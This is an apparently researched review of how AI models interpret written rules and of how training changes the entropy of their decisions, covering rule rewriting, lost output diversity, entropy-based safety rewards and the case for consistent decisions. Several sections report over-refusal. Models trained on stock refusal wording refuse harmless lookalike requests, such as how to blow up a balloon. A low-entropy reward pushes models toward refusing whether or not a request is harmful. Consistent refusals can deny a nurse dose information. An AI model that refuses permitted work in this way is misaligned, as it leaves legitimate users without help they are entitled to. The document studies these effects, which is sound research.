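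| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgement | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Most strategies helped, but none worked best for every rule. Negative implication helped most with the rules on equality and human control, and least with the one on assumptions about the user.

Restricting readers to fewer interpretations can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that it cannot unless models fail to follow the instructions. If three of four interpretations lead to "yes" and one leads to "no", the entropy is 0.81 bits. Ruling out two of the "yes" interpretations raises it to 1 bit. A developer therefore has to test each strategy on each rule.

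The developer also has to decide which interpretation is right. Under a rule to minimise harm, one reader might count only physical injury, while another might include damage to someone's reputation. Readers could come to agree on either interpretation, but a model trained on the narrow one would behave differently from a model trained on the broad one.

### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to change the wording. For this experiment, one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, played all the readers by judging each response under the 12 strategies in turn. A smaller model proposed new wordings that would bring the 12 verdicts together. The researchers rewrote the five rules that divided these readers most and tested the results on 5,000 new conversations:

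| Original requirement | Rewritten requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and related rights | Not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
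| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These figures measure how well one model agrees with itself under different instructions. They don't establish that models from different developers would agree on the new rules.

The torture rule shows how a rewrite can reduce entropy by asking for less. Suppose a response consists of a pasta recipe. A literal reader could fail it under the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would pass it. The new rule only forbids support for torture, so both readers pass the recipe. They would also both pass a neutral history of the slave trade, which the original rule might fault for not condemning slavery. (The paper's discussion describes the change in the opposite direction, but its list of rules gives "discourage and oppose"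 as the original.)

The rewrite clarifies whether the rule applies to unrelated topics, which the original didn't specify. But it also removes the duty to speak against torture when the topic comes up. A developer could have kept that duty by limiting it to conversations about torture.

Entropy is zero whenever every reader gives the same verdict, so a rule that no response could break would score perfectly. Buyl and colleagues describe a related trade-off in which making principles more specific can reduce conflicts between them but may leave more cases that no principle covers.

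He and colleagues used two safeguards against changes in meaning. The first was a penalty for large edits when they trained the rewriting model with reinforcement learning. If $\bar D$ is the average entropy on the training cases and $E$ is the share of the text that changed, the reward was

$$R = 0.8\,(1-\bar D)+0.2\,(1-E)$$

The edit penalty is weak. Suppose a rewrite changes 30% of the text and lowers entropy on hard cases from 0.95 to 0.05. The reward rises from 0.24 to 0.90, and the penalty subtracts only 0.06. The penalty for adding the word "not" is even smaller, although that can reverse a rule's meaning.

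As a second safeguard, seven annotators scored each rewrite 1 if it mostly preserved the meaning, −1 if it changed the meaning significantly and 0 if they were unsure. The researchers then chose the rewrite with the lowest entropy among those that most annotators accepted. The new torture rule averaged 0.43, so one or two of the seven thought its meaning had changed significantly. Most annotators did not accept a very similar version, which told models not to "encourage, condone, or express approval of" torture. All seven accepted a version that kept the duty to condemn and oppose torture.

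The annotators did catch worse failures. They overwhelmingly rejected a rewrite of the rule on long-term risks that demanded "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". The rewrite came from an alternative method that relied on prompting and had no edit penalty.

More detailed rules can also lead readers to agree on a wrong answer. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested this on the question of which requirements an automated checker can verify, using an answer key. Adding a decision procedure and worked examples reduced the share of contested cases by 30.9 percentage points for the EU AI Act and 19.6 points for American financial rules. The paper concludes that the extra detail suppressed disagreement instead of resolving it, although it improved accuracy on some of the cases it affected. A developer can guard against this by writing test cases with intended verdicts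 and checking that a rewritten rule still produces those verdicts.

### Why competent readers differ

Readers can agree on what each principle means and still disagree about a case because they rank the principles differently. Buyl and colleagues measured these rankings in two sets of human preference data. Whenever two principles favoured different responses, the researchers recorded which principle an annotator's choice supported. They turned these results into priority scores, much as chess ratings turn wins and losses into a ranking. They defined the discrepancy between two annotators as the share of principle pairs the two rank in opposite orders.

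On one dataset, GPT-4o's ranking of the principles differed from the human annotators' on 35% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on 37% and DeepSeek-V3's on 53%. Two random rankings would differ on 50%. On the other dataset, DeepSeek-V3's ranking differed on only 16%, so a model's apparent priorities depend a good deal on the cases. Where readers disagree because they rank the principles differently, clearer definitions of each principle won't help much, and the specification needs to state which principle takes priority and when.

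The choice of reader also affects what counts as a clear case. GPT-4o went against the consensus of the principles in less than 1% of clear cases in the first dataset, compared with 9.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15.6% for DeepSeek-V3. But GPT-4o had also judged which response each principle favoured, so its low rate mostly reflects agreement with its own judgements. Some of the other models' apparent violations may be reasonable differences in interpretation.

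A model may even apply the same rule differently when it is given other rules as well. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, had six judge models check 500 conversations against 57 simplified rules from OpenAI's specification, first one rule at a time and then all together. Depending on the judge, verdicts changed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, nearly always towards fewer violations. In one conversation, an assistant said that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given that rule alone, but found no violation when given all 57.

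The two main studies are hard to compare because Zhang and colleagues' judges read the whole specification, while He and colleagues' judges read one rule at a time. Liao and colleagues found that either training a judge or rewriting the rules reduced inconsistency in judgments, and they conclude that faults in both the judge and the rules contribute to it.

Including cases that a rule plainly settles is one way to tell a faulty reader from an unclear rule. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) did this by rewording safety policies and recording when four judges changed their verdicts. Between 53% and 72% of the changes had a reasonable explanation, because the case was ambiguous or the new wording was not quite equivalent. Another 18–43% occurred on clear cases with equivalent wordings. In one of these, moving an irrelevant exception to the start of the policy reversed a verdict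 that the judge had given every time before. The paper treats the 18–43% range as an upper bound, since moving a clause can change its emphasis. Clarifying the policy would not fix such errors, because the rule was already clear.

### Four combinations of variation

Separating variation within each model from disagreement between models helps to narrow down the cause. There are four combinations:

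| Within each model | Between models | What it suggests | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low entropy | Low disagreement | The rule settles the case | Shared training data or a shared mistake |
| Low entropy | High disagreement | Training filled a gap in the rule differently in each model | Different specifications, or one model's error |
| High entropy | Low disagreement | The rule leaves competing principles closely balanced | Missing facts, or two equally good responses |
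| High entropy | High disagreement | The rule is unclear, and training pushes each model in a different direction | Unreliable readers, or sensitivity to wording |

The models have similar odds of each decision in the third row and different odds in the last row. If five models refuse 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the time, their average decision entropy is 0.74 bits, and differences between the models add 0.26 bits.

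The second row describes the gaps that sampling a single model would miss. These gaps can arise because a model that applies an ambiguous rule has to choose one interpretation (*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, 2026).

He and colleagues' five models disagreed more about the equality rule than about any other, with an average entropy of 0.81 bits, but each model's own verdict may have been firm. When Qwen 2.5 32B judged responses under different reading strategies, its verdicts on that rule had an entropy of at most 0.029 bits, the lowest of all 56 rules. This is only indirect evidence of firmness, because changing the strategy is not the same as resampling.

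When each model answers a factual question consistently but the models disagree with one another, some of them may be confidently wrong. The same pattern is not a warning of error on value questions with several defensible answers. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when each model's answers hardly varied, models disagreed with one another more on wrong answers than on right ones.

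### Studies that measure both

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured variation within and between models on the same everyday moral dilemmas. Each model judged each dilemma three times. Two verdicts from the same model differed about 6% of the time, while verdicts from two different models differed 29% of the time. Most of the variation was therefore between models that were each quite consistent, as in the second row of the table. But the models had no specification to interpret, so the result doesn't show that a written rule was unclear.

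Tests of reasoning models suggest that hesitation and disagreement often occur on the same dilemmas. When one model rechecked its conclusion in its reasoning trace, other models did the same on that dilemma 85% of the time. Models agreed on 24.6% of verdicts when they rechecked a lot and 81.7% when they rechecked little.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that, much as with the moral verdicts, individual safety judges applying written criteria were reasonably consistent with themselves but disagreed substantially with one another. The paper notes that raw agreement can hide this disagreement when nearly every response gets the same label, such as "safe".

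Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, developed a score that separates the two kinds of variation for any written policy. They ask each reader whether the policy permits a case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. Consider a policy that students can't use AI for homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. A reader who answers "no" to both questions gets a value of 0.5, while one who finds the case clearly permitted gets 1 and one who finds it clearly prohibited gets 0. If $x_k$ is the value for reader $k$, $\bar x$ is the average over $\ell$ readers and $s^2$ is the variance between them, then

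$$4\bar x(1-\bar x)=\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}x_k(1-x_k)+4s^2$$

As in the earlier identity for entropy, the first term on the right measures indecision within readers and the second measures disagreement between them. In the automated version, one model plays every reader under different personas, so the score doesn't compare separately trained models. The score also measures indecision from the answers to two opposite questions instead of from repeated samples.

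Liao and colleagues come closest to making the missing measurement for a developer's specification. They sampled five verdicts at temperature 1 from each of six judges on the same rules and conversations, enough to roughly estimate the variation within each judge and between judges. But they averaged the five verdicts, so their results don't distinguish a rule on which each judge's own verdicts vary from one on which each judge is consistent but the judges disagree.

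## What training does to entropy

Post-training usually makes a language model's answers less varied, but the resulting low entropy is not always a sign of settled values. Training can lower entropy by teaching a model what its developer's rules require, but also by teaching it stock phrases, having it copy a few other models, or rewarding it for being predictable. In one experiment, removing the stock refusal sentence from the training data raised entropy more than twentyfold on harmful requests, yet the model refused them just as often.

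### Fewer distinct answers after training

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 assistant for each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers were grouped as having the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for every such question, so it detects errors among them no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). Token entropy was a weak signal on the same questions, with an AUROC of 0.603.

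Post-training seems to cause much of this uniformity. The assistant's answers formed a single group on 28.5% of the first 200 questions, compared with 1% for the same model before post-training.

These figures depend heavily on how the answers are grouped. Liu's main method ignores meaning and compares the pairs of adjacent characters in two answers. It puts them in the same group if they share at least 40% of all the pairs that appear in either. By this rule, "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney" belong together, because they share about 70%. Other methods gave very different results:

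| Grouping method | Questions | Answers form one group |
|---|---|---|
| Shared character pairs | 790 | 40% |
| Similar embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) | 790 | 79% |
| Shared character pairs | 200 | 28.5% |
| Two-way entailment, as in standard semantic entropy | 200 | 6–9% |

Entailment has the opposite fault, since it separates answers that make the same point with different supporting details. Answer length also affects the grouping. In Liu's test on 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one group dropped from 32% to 8% when the model could write 200 tokens instead of 40.

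One of Liu's checks also gives an impossible result. Requiring answers to share more character pairs to be grouped together should reduce the share of questions whose answers form a single group, but the reported share rises from 28% to 55% as the requirement increases from 30% to 50%. Either the figures or the description of the method must be wrong. The comparison before and after post-training is more reliable than the 40% figure because it applies one method to both versions of the model.

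### Which stage narrows the answers

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference training comes next. A common form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Liu compared the stages in two families of models whose developers had released the intermediate versions:

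| Family | Stage | Questions with one group (of 200) | Average groups per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Before post-training | 0 | 9.28 |
| Zephyr | After example responses | 3 | 8.63 |
| Zephyr | After preference training | 8 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 | Before post-training | 0 | 9.46 |
| Tulu 3 | After example responses | 0 | 9.02 |
| Tulu 3 | After preference training and further reinforcement learning | 1 | 9.31 |

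Liu concludes that preference training is the main cause of the lost variety. In Zephyr, the evidence for this is an increase from three questions to eight. The average number of groups fell about as much during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and in Tulu 3 the average rose again in the last stage. The Qwen model with the largest loss has no public intermediate version, so Liu could not trace its loss to a training stage.

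Zephyr's token entropy better supports Liu's conclusion. It fell by 10% during supervised fine-tuning and by a further 24% during preference training, both relative to its level before post-training. A model can therefore become much more predictable from word to word while still giving about eight distinguishable answers out of ten.

The training data may matter as much as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the Olmo 3 models through each stage of post-training on 15 tasks, measuring diversity as the average distance between the embeddings of 16 responses. The Think models, which learned from the reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of their original diversity during supervised fine-tuning and 4% during preference training. The Instruct models, whose examples came from more sources, lost 38% and 23% in the same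 two stages. Models that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

The developers started the Instruct models from a version of Think that had already lost most of its diversity, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. But it does count against blaming preference training alone. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) argues that the loss of entropy in reinforcement learning does not depend on any particular algorithm.

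On tasks with checkable answers, some of the lost diversity comes from models making fewer mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated that fewer wrong answers accounted for 62% of the loss on one set of programming problems. On an instruction-following test, the figure was 17%, and the rest came from less variety among correct responses. Value questions have no answer key, so the two kinds of loss can't be separated.

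Similar texts can also express different verdicts. Training reduced the diversity of the Think model's answers by 78% on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested topics, but a classifier still found more contradictions than agreements among them. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing several points of view or was incoherent.

### Rewarding a model for predictable responses

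Some researchers lower entropy on purpose. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, noticed that models tend to have lower token entropy when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. They turned this difference into a training method, Safety Instincts Reinforcement Learning, which needs no labels or human judgements. It has four steps:

1. The model writes four responses to a prompt.
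2. The software averages the token entropy over each response. For response $i$ with $T$ tokens, this is $\bar H_i = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_{i,t}$, where $H_{i,t}$ is the entropy of the probabilities for token $t$.
3. The reward is the negative of that average, $r_i = -\bar H_i$, so more predictable responses earn more.
4. The software compares each reward with the others in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

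Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose two refusals have average entropies of 0.4 and 0.5, and two compliant answers have 1.1 and 1.2. Their $A_i$ values are about 1.1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.1, so the model learns to refuse whether or not the request was harmful.

In Llama 3.1 8B, safe responses had an average entropy of 0.477 and harmful ones 1.161. Harmful responses also had higher average entropy in the other three models, but the entropies of safe and harmful responses overlapped considerably. If Llama's entropies followed bell curves of equal width, a random harmful response would have higher entropy than a random safe one about 76% of the time.

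Shen and colleagues trained each model on about 15,000 prompts from a safety dataset, then tested it on 100 harmful requests in many adversarial versions. The defence rate is the share that the model refused. For Llama 3.1 8B, it changed as follows:

| Reward | Defence rate |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.3% |
| Low entropy | 99.1% |
| High entropy (reversed reward) | 72.1% |
| Random | 85.2% |
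| Low perplexity (text the model itself finds likely) | 98.7% |

The random and reversed reward controls show that extra training alone did not cause the improvement, and that the direction of the entropy reward matters. The model's scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning changed little or improved slightly under the low-entropy reward.

Shen and colleagues report that with longer training, the models became increasingly conservative and sometimes refused harmless questions, and their scores on mathematics problems rose at first and then fell. The researchers therefore used the models from step 30 of training, before these effects grew. A weaker drift penalty raised the defence rate to 99.7% but cut a general reasoning score by 5.6 points, which they attribute to overfitting to refusals. Their benchmarks did not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so the number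 of needless refusals is unknown.

### Conviction or stock wording

Shen and colleagues interpret the entropy gap as evidence that models "know" when they should refuse. On this view, the reward trains a model to act on a conviction it already has.

A simpler explanation is that refusals are formulaic. Once a model has written "I'm sorry, but I", it has few likely ways to continue, whereas a helpful answer can take many forms. Its refusals would therefore have low average entropy even if it chose at random between refusing and complying.

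Suppose a model refuses a request half the time, and that its first token reveals the decision. That token has an entropy of 1 bit whichever way the choice goes. A refusal continues with 19 tokens of stock wording at 0.1 bits each, while a helpful answer continues with 299 tokens at 1 bit each:

| Response | Entropy of the first token | Average over the response |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 bit | 0.15 bits |
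| Helpful answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The model is equally likely to refuse or help, but a reward for low average entropy would favour its refusals. With enough training it would refuse every time, and its decision entropy would fall from 1 bit to zero, even though nothing in the training would have determined whether refusing was right.

Several results from Shen and colleagues fit this explanation. Shen and colleagues describe safety training as teaching a set of "refusal templates", which naturally have low entropy. When they sorted tokens by function, phrases such as "I cannot" and "Sorry" had the lowest entropy. The low-perplexity reward worked almost as well as the low-entropy one, as expected if any reward for predictable text favours stock refusals. The reversed reward doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because it would make refusals rarer whether their low entropy came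 from conviction or from wording.

The choice of prompts is another limitation. A model should refuse nearly all the requests in the safety test, so a model that had learned to refuse almost anything alarming would score well. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model handles borderline requests, where unsettled values are most likely to matter.

### The same decision in different words

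Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, came closer to separating the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse. They divided each of 256 responses to unsafe requests into a stock refusal sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that") and an explanation of the danger. They trained copies of four base models on different combinations of these parts, mixed with 1,024 ordinary examples, while keeping the requests and training settings the same.

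For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| | Refusal sentence and explanation | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|
| First-token entropy on harmful requests | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| First-token entropy on harmless lookalikes | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Harmful requests granted | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless lookalikes granted | 39% | 71% |

The two versions complied with harmful requests equally rarely, but first-token entropy was about 28 times as high without the stock sentence. The other three models showed the same pattern. An evaluator who used token entropy to measure conviction would conclude that the version with the stock sentence was far surer that harmful requests are wrong, although the versions differed mainly in how they had learned to begin a refusal.

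The experiment doesn't completely rule out that one version's decisions were less settled than the other's. Kim and Kim took one response per request under greedy decoding, so they did not measure decision entropy. On a second, smaller set of harmful requests, the version trained only on explanations complied 6% of the time, compared with 2% for the other version. Sampling many responses to each request would show whether the explanation-only version's decisions were also less consistent.

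The version with lower entropy was also worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, it refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. It refused or only partly answered 61% of harmless requests that sound harmful, compared with 29% for the version trained only on explanations. It was therefore often wrong on these requests even when its entropy was low.

Repetition was part of the problem, along with the refusal itself. When every explanation in the safety examples began with "Thank you for asking!", the trained model granted only 44% of the lookalikes, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one raised the figure from 39% to 55%, still below the 71% for explanations alone. In Gemma 2 9B, however, varying the sentence made almost no difference.

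Kim and Kim also tested whether a model can learn to associate a refusal sentence with a single word. They added the sentence only to responses to unsafe requests containing "shoot", which made up about a fifth of the safety examples. The model then complied with 72% of harmless requests containing "shoot", down from 88%. Its behaviour hardly changed on three of four other risky words, but compliance on the fourth, "money", fell from 60% to 42%, even though the examples with that word had no refusal sentence.

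### How refusals reach harmless questions

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer an explanation for this spread. Each training example changes the model's parameters, which also changes its responses to other prompts. If $x$ is a training prompt with response $y$, the effect on another prompt $x'$ is roughly

$$\Delta P(y \mid x') \propto K(x', x)$$

where $K$ measures how similarly the two prompts depend on the parameters. When $K$ is large, teaching the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $x'$.

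In the experiments, harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, such as a question about eliminating people and one about eliminating jobs at a company, had a high $K$ throughout safety training. Their refusal rates rose together. In two of the three models, safety training raised the refusal rate above 90% for harmful prompts, but also above 20% for lookalikes.

Lu and colleagues also tracked responses to one ordinary prompt asking what happens when a hurricane forms. Early in training, the probability of a refusal reached about 10%. If the rest of the probability was on helpful answers, the decision entropy was 0.47 bits, even though the question raises no conflict of values. A developer who looked only at entropy could therefore search for a gap in the rules when the training had actually generalized too broadly.

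A reward for low entropy could make this kind of error permanent. If a model refuses a harmless request 10% of the time and its refusals use stock wording, they will receive a higher reward than its helpful answers whenever both appear in a group. Each round would then make refusals more common, until the model refused consistently and no longer showed the entropy that might have exposed the problem. This is a prediction from the formula, but it fits the needless refusals that Shen and colleagues saw in longer training.

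### Training on moral disagreement

Training can also aim to reproduce human disagreement. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of moral judgements. In the *dilemmas*, people had said which of two actions was less ethical. The *anecdotes* came from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers also tested GPT-4o without this training. It put about 90% of its probability on one answer to the dilemmas, whatever the scenario.

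They compared the models' probabilities with people's judgements using cross-entropy loss, which is lower for a better match. A model that answered 50–50 every time would score $\ln 2$, or 0.693, whatever people thought:

| Model | Dilemmas before | Dilemmas after | Anecdotes before | Anecdotes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.670 | 0.665 |
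| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 | 0.853 | 0.601 |

Every score improved, but on the dilemmas two of the three trained models were still slightly worse than a constant 50–50 answer. Those two may mostly have learned to be less confident, not which dilemmas divide people. The anecdotes are better evidence of learning, because all three models scored below 0.693, the cross-entropy of a constant 50–50 answer. A second loss, based on a statistical model of how people's votes vary, also fell by 24–32% on the anecdotes. But older and much smaller language models trained on the same data had better cross-entropy scores.

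An average loss also can't show whether a model is more uncertain about contested cases than uncontested ones. If training raised entropy equally on both, it would have added noise rather than moral uncertainty. This question remained open when Dickerson and colleagues trained models on kidney decisions.

Training for firmer moral verdicts has a similar weakness. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model by comparing its own arguments in pairs and rewarding the better ones. Afterwards it hedged much less, with indirect advice falling from 25.5% to 6.2% of responses, and used "must" and "should" more often. It also became less sensitive to the order of the options. But it became slightly more willing to accept a user's framing, and its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

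The greater consistency did not extend to all of the model's judgements. When it compared two arguments written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in 38.5% of pairs, up from about 30% before training. On the dilemmas, four arbitrary worked examples in the prompt, without any training, cut order-related changes from 14.3% to 4.3%. This was a larger reduction than training achieved, although the examples are unlikely to have settled the model's moral views.

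### How much low entropy reveals

These experiments show that training can lower entropy without settling the question being asked. The strongest evidence comes from Kim and Kim, who changed the form of the training responses but kept the requests the same, and from the reward that favoured predictable text regardless of its content. Preference training, narrow example data and repeated wording can all have this effect, so the cause can't be identified from the fall in entropy alone.

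This also limits what an evaluator can infer from a finished model, because low entropy is weak evidence of a settled value whenever training makes a model decisive about nearly everything. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a specification settles half of a set of requests, and that the trained model decides consistently on 95% of the settled requests and 80% of the open ones. A consistent decision then raises the chance that a request is settled from 50% to only 54%. A split decision is more informative, raising the chance that the request is open from 50% to 80%.

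A developer could measure the problem directly by training several copies of a model on the same specification, with different random seeds and different samples of annotators. If every copy makes the same decision, the specification or something else they share determined it. If each copy is consistent but the copies disagree, the decision came from chance differences in training.

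## Whether training should lower entropy on value-laden decisions

Training should usually make a model decide identical requests the same way. But if training only strengthens whichever answer was already slightly more common, the model becomes consistent without anyone having judged which answer is better. A model can act consistently and still say that it is unsure, so developers don't have to choose between random behaviour and false confidence.

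Suppose a user asks for two verses of a copyrighted poem to read at a funeral. The developer's rules forbid reproducing whole works but don't mention excerpts, and the model refuses half the time.

### The case for consistent decisions

If two people send this request, there is a 50% chance that one gets the verses and the other doesn't, which is hard to defend as fair. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) requires its assistant to apply the same reasoning and standards across similar situations. In one example, a user submits the same geometry proof under the names Mike and Maria, and the assistant violates this requirement by giving Mike 5 and then Maria 4.5. A model whose scores varied at random would sometimes fail this test without any bias about names, and Maria couldn't tell whether bias or chance had lowered her score.

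However, a model can treat users equally and still treat them all badly. If quoting the verses is harmless, a model that always refuses fails everyone, while one that refuses half the time fails only half. When the developer has no idea which decision is right, making the model consistent doesn't change the expected share of mistakes. Instead of being wrong half the time, the model has an even chance of being wrong every time or never. Consistency reduces mistakes only if the developer has some reason to think the chosen decision is the better one.

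Consistent decisions are also easier to predict. OpenAI gives this as a reason for writing specific guidance even where a model might work out the right behaviour from general principles. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) imagine a case with much higher stakes, in which one country is six months behind another in AI. If the leaders of the country that is behind can't tell whether the rival's AI would help to depose them, they may threaten to attack the rival's data centres. They are less likely to do so if both countries have negotiated and verified the rules for their AI systems. An AI that followed those rules only most of the time would offer little reassurance.

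But low entropy on each prompt doesn't guarantee this kind of predictability. A model can be consistent under each wording and still reverse its decision between wordings, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in tests by Libert and colleagues. For behaviour to be predictable, training has to make decisions agree across equivalent wordings as well as across samples.

Small safety tests can miss rare failures. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 1,000 samples, a test with 20 samples will miss the failure 98% of the time, but a million such requests will produce about 1,000 harmful answers. If training removes the failure entirely, a small test becomes a good guide to what users will see. But if training only makes it ten times rarer, harm falls tenfold and the same test will miss the remaining failures 99.8% of the time. Lower entropy then makes the model safer without making the test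 much more informative.

The argument about persistence is stronger. If a model refuses a request only some of the time, a user can get around the refusal by asking again, whether for the verses or for something dangerous. OpenAI also tells its models not to let users argue them into a new interpretation of the rules. In one example from the Model Spec, a user says he enjoys reading erotica with his wife and asks why the assistant won't write some. The assistant violates the spec if it accepts his argument and writes the erotica.

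Making refusals consistent prevents only the easiest way around them, which is to resend the same request. Users can still reword it. Consistency also makes mistaken refusals harder for legitimate users to overcome. If a model only sometimes refuses a nurse's question about dangerous drug doses, she can try again, but if it always refuses, she gets no answer. A model that refuses more consistently therefore has more need to explain what would change its decision or where else the user can get help.

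### Decisions settled by accident

A common argument for preserving entropy is that developers can use it to find gaps in their rules. If they train the model to give one answer before examining a gap, they lose the evidence of it, and the new answer looks like a deliberate policy.

Training toward the majority answer is especially risky when the split is close. If the model refuses the funeral request exactly half the time, there is no true majority, but a sample of 20 responses will contain one 82% of the time. If the true refusal rate is 55%, there is still a 25% chance that most of the 20 responses will comply. Training on the sample's majority can therefore teach the model to give every user an answer that was in the majority only by chance.

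Chance can also enter earlier, during training. He and colleagues describe constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic in which a model critiques and revises its responses using randomly selected principles. The selection, and the way the model interprets the principles, help determine what the final model learns. The method leaves no record of why the model learned one interpretation, whereas courts interpreting an unclear law can consult records of the legislature's debates.

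Still, a developer can keep the evidence without exposing users to the randomness. Before the last stage of training, the developer could sample the model's decisions, store the results and save a copy of the model. An evaluator could then run new kinds of requests through that copy after release. The earlier copy's answers may vary more on every topic, so the evaluator would have to compare how much they vary on a new request with how much they vary on requests that the rules clearly settle. The need for evidence is therefore a reason to preserve entropy in a model used for testing, but it gives little reason to preserve it in the model that people use.

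There are better reasons to leave some *rules* open. He and colleagues note that lawmakers may choose broad wording to help them agree, or because they can't foresee every situation, but argue that openness is safer when institutions guard against misinterpretation. American courts, for example, can strike down criminal laws too vague to guide behaviour, and they follow earlier rulings in new cases.

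A judge who applies an open standard decides each case for stated reasons rather than by lot, and the ruling guides later cases. A developer could do the same with the funeral request by recording a decision and its reasons, then training the model to treat similar requests the same way. Entropy would fall on those requests, and the developer could leave the general question of excerpts open until harder cases arose.

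### Showing that people disagree

Another argument for a spread of answers is that reasonable people disagree. Dickerson and colleagues argue that a model that always recommends the same patient for a kidney hides this disagreement and makes its choice look more authoritative and harder to contest.

Random variation does little to solve this problem for an individual user. Suppose people split 70–30 on a moral question and a model answers in the same proportions. Out of ten users who each ask once, about seven will get the majority view and three the minority view, but none will learn that people disagree.

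Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect a range of values:

| Type of pluralism | What the model does | Does it need varied decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Describes the range of reasonable views in one answer | No |
| Steerable | Answers from a particular perspective on request | No, once the perspective is fixed |
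| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Yes, wherever that population is divided |

Distributional pluralism, in which a model gives each answer about as often as a population does, is useful for simulating surveys. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models before and after post-training and found that the trained versions generally matched people's survey answers less well. That makes the trained models less useful for survey research, but it doesn't justify giving each person who wants moral advice a randomly chosen opinion.

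For advice, an Overton answer is more informative because every user sees the disagreement. The developer still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include. By default, OpenAI wants its assistant to explain different perspectives on euthanasia without taking a side, but to say clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

However, an Overton answer can't settle what to do. A model can describe both sides of a debate about copyright, but it must still either quote the two verses or not. Steering could help if the publisher runs the model and authorises the quotation. OpenAI limits this option by not letting businesses override the Model Spec's copyright rule. In one example, a developer sets up a library assistant to supply any book in full, but the assistant should still refuse.

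### One arbitrary rule applied everywhere

Consistency can also do harm when an arbitrary decision reaches too many people. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary decision doesn't usually wrong the person it affects, but they worry that many institutions may use the same algorithm, or similar ones trained on the same data, and so shut the same people out of a wide range of opportunities.

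Suppose ten employers each use a hiring rule that rejects half of all qualified applicants for no good reason. A qualified applicant will get five rejections on average, whether or not the employers use the same rule. But the chance of being rejected by all ten is about 0.1% if the rules are independent and 50% if the employers share one rule. Creel and Hellman suggest adding randomness so that the same applicants are less likely to be rejected everywhere.

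That remedy makes most sense for scarce things, such as jobs, because not everyone can have one and a lottery spreads the chances. A model's answers aren't scarce. It can quote the poem to every mourner, so there is no need to decide by lottery who hears it.

The concern about exclusion still applies to refusals, because a consistent but mistaken rule hurts the same people every time, whereas random refusals are spread across all users. For example, a model that refuses every question about dangerous drug doses may fail nurses and carers hundreds of times, while most users never notice. A developer who makes such decisions consistent should check whom the mistakes harm, as well as how many there are.

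Differences between models offer another way to avoid shutting some users out entirely. MacAskill and Davidson compare AI companies to employers who choose the personality of everyone in the future workforce, and suggest that the best world probably has AI systems with many different characters. If companies settle borderline questions differently, a mourner whom one model refuses can try another, while each model remains predictable. This works well for harmless requests but badly for dangerous ones, because a user needs only one permissive model. MacAskill and Davidson also think there may be only a handful of leading companies and that they may copy one another, which would reduce the variety.

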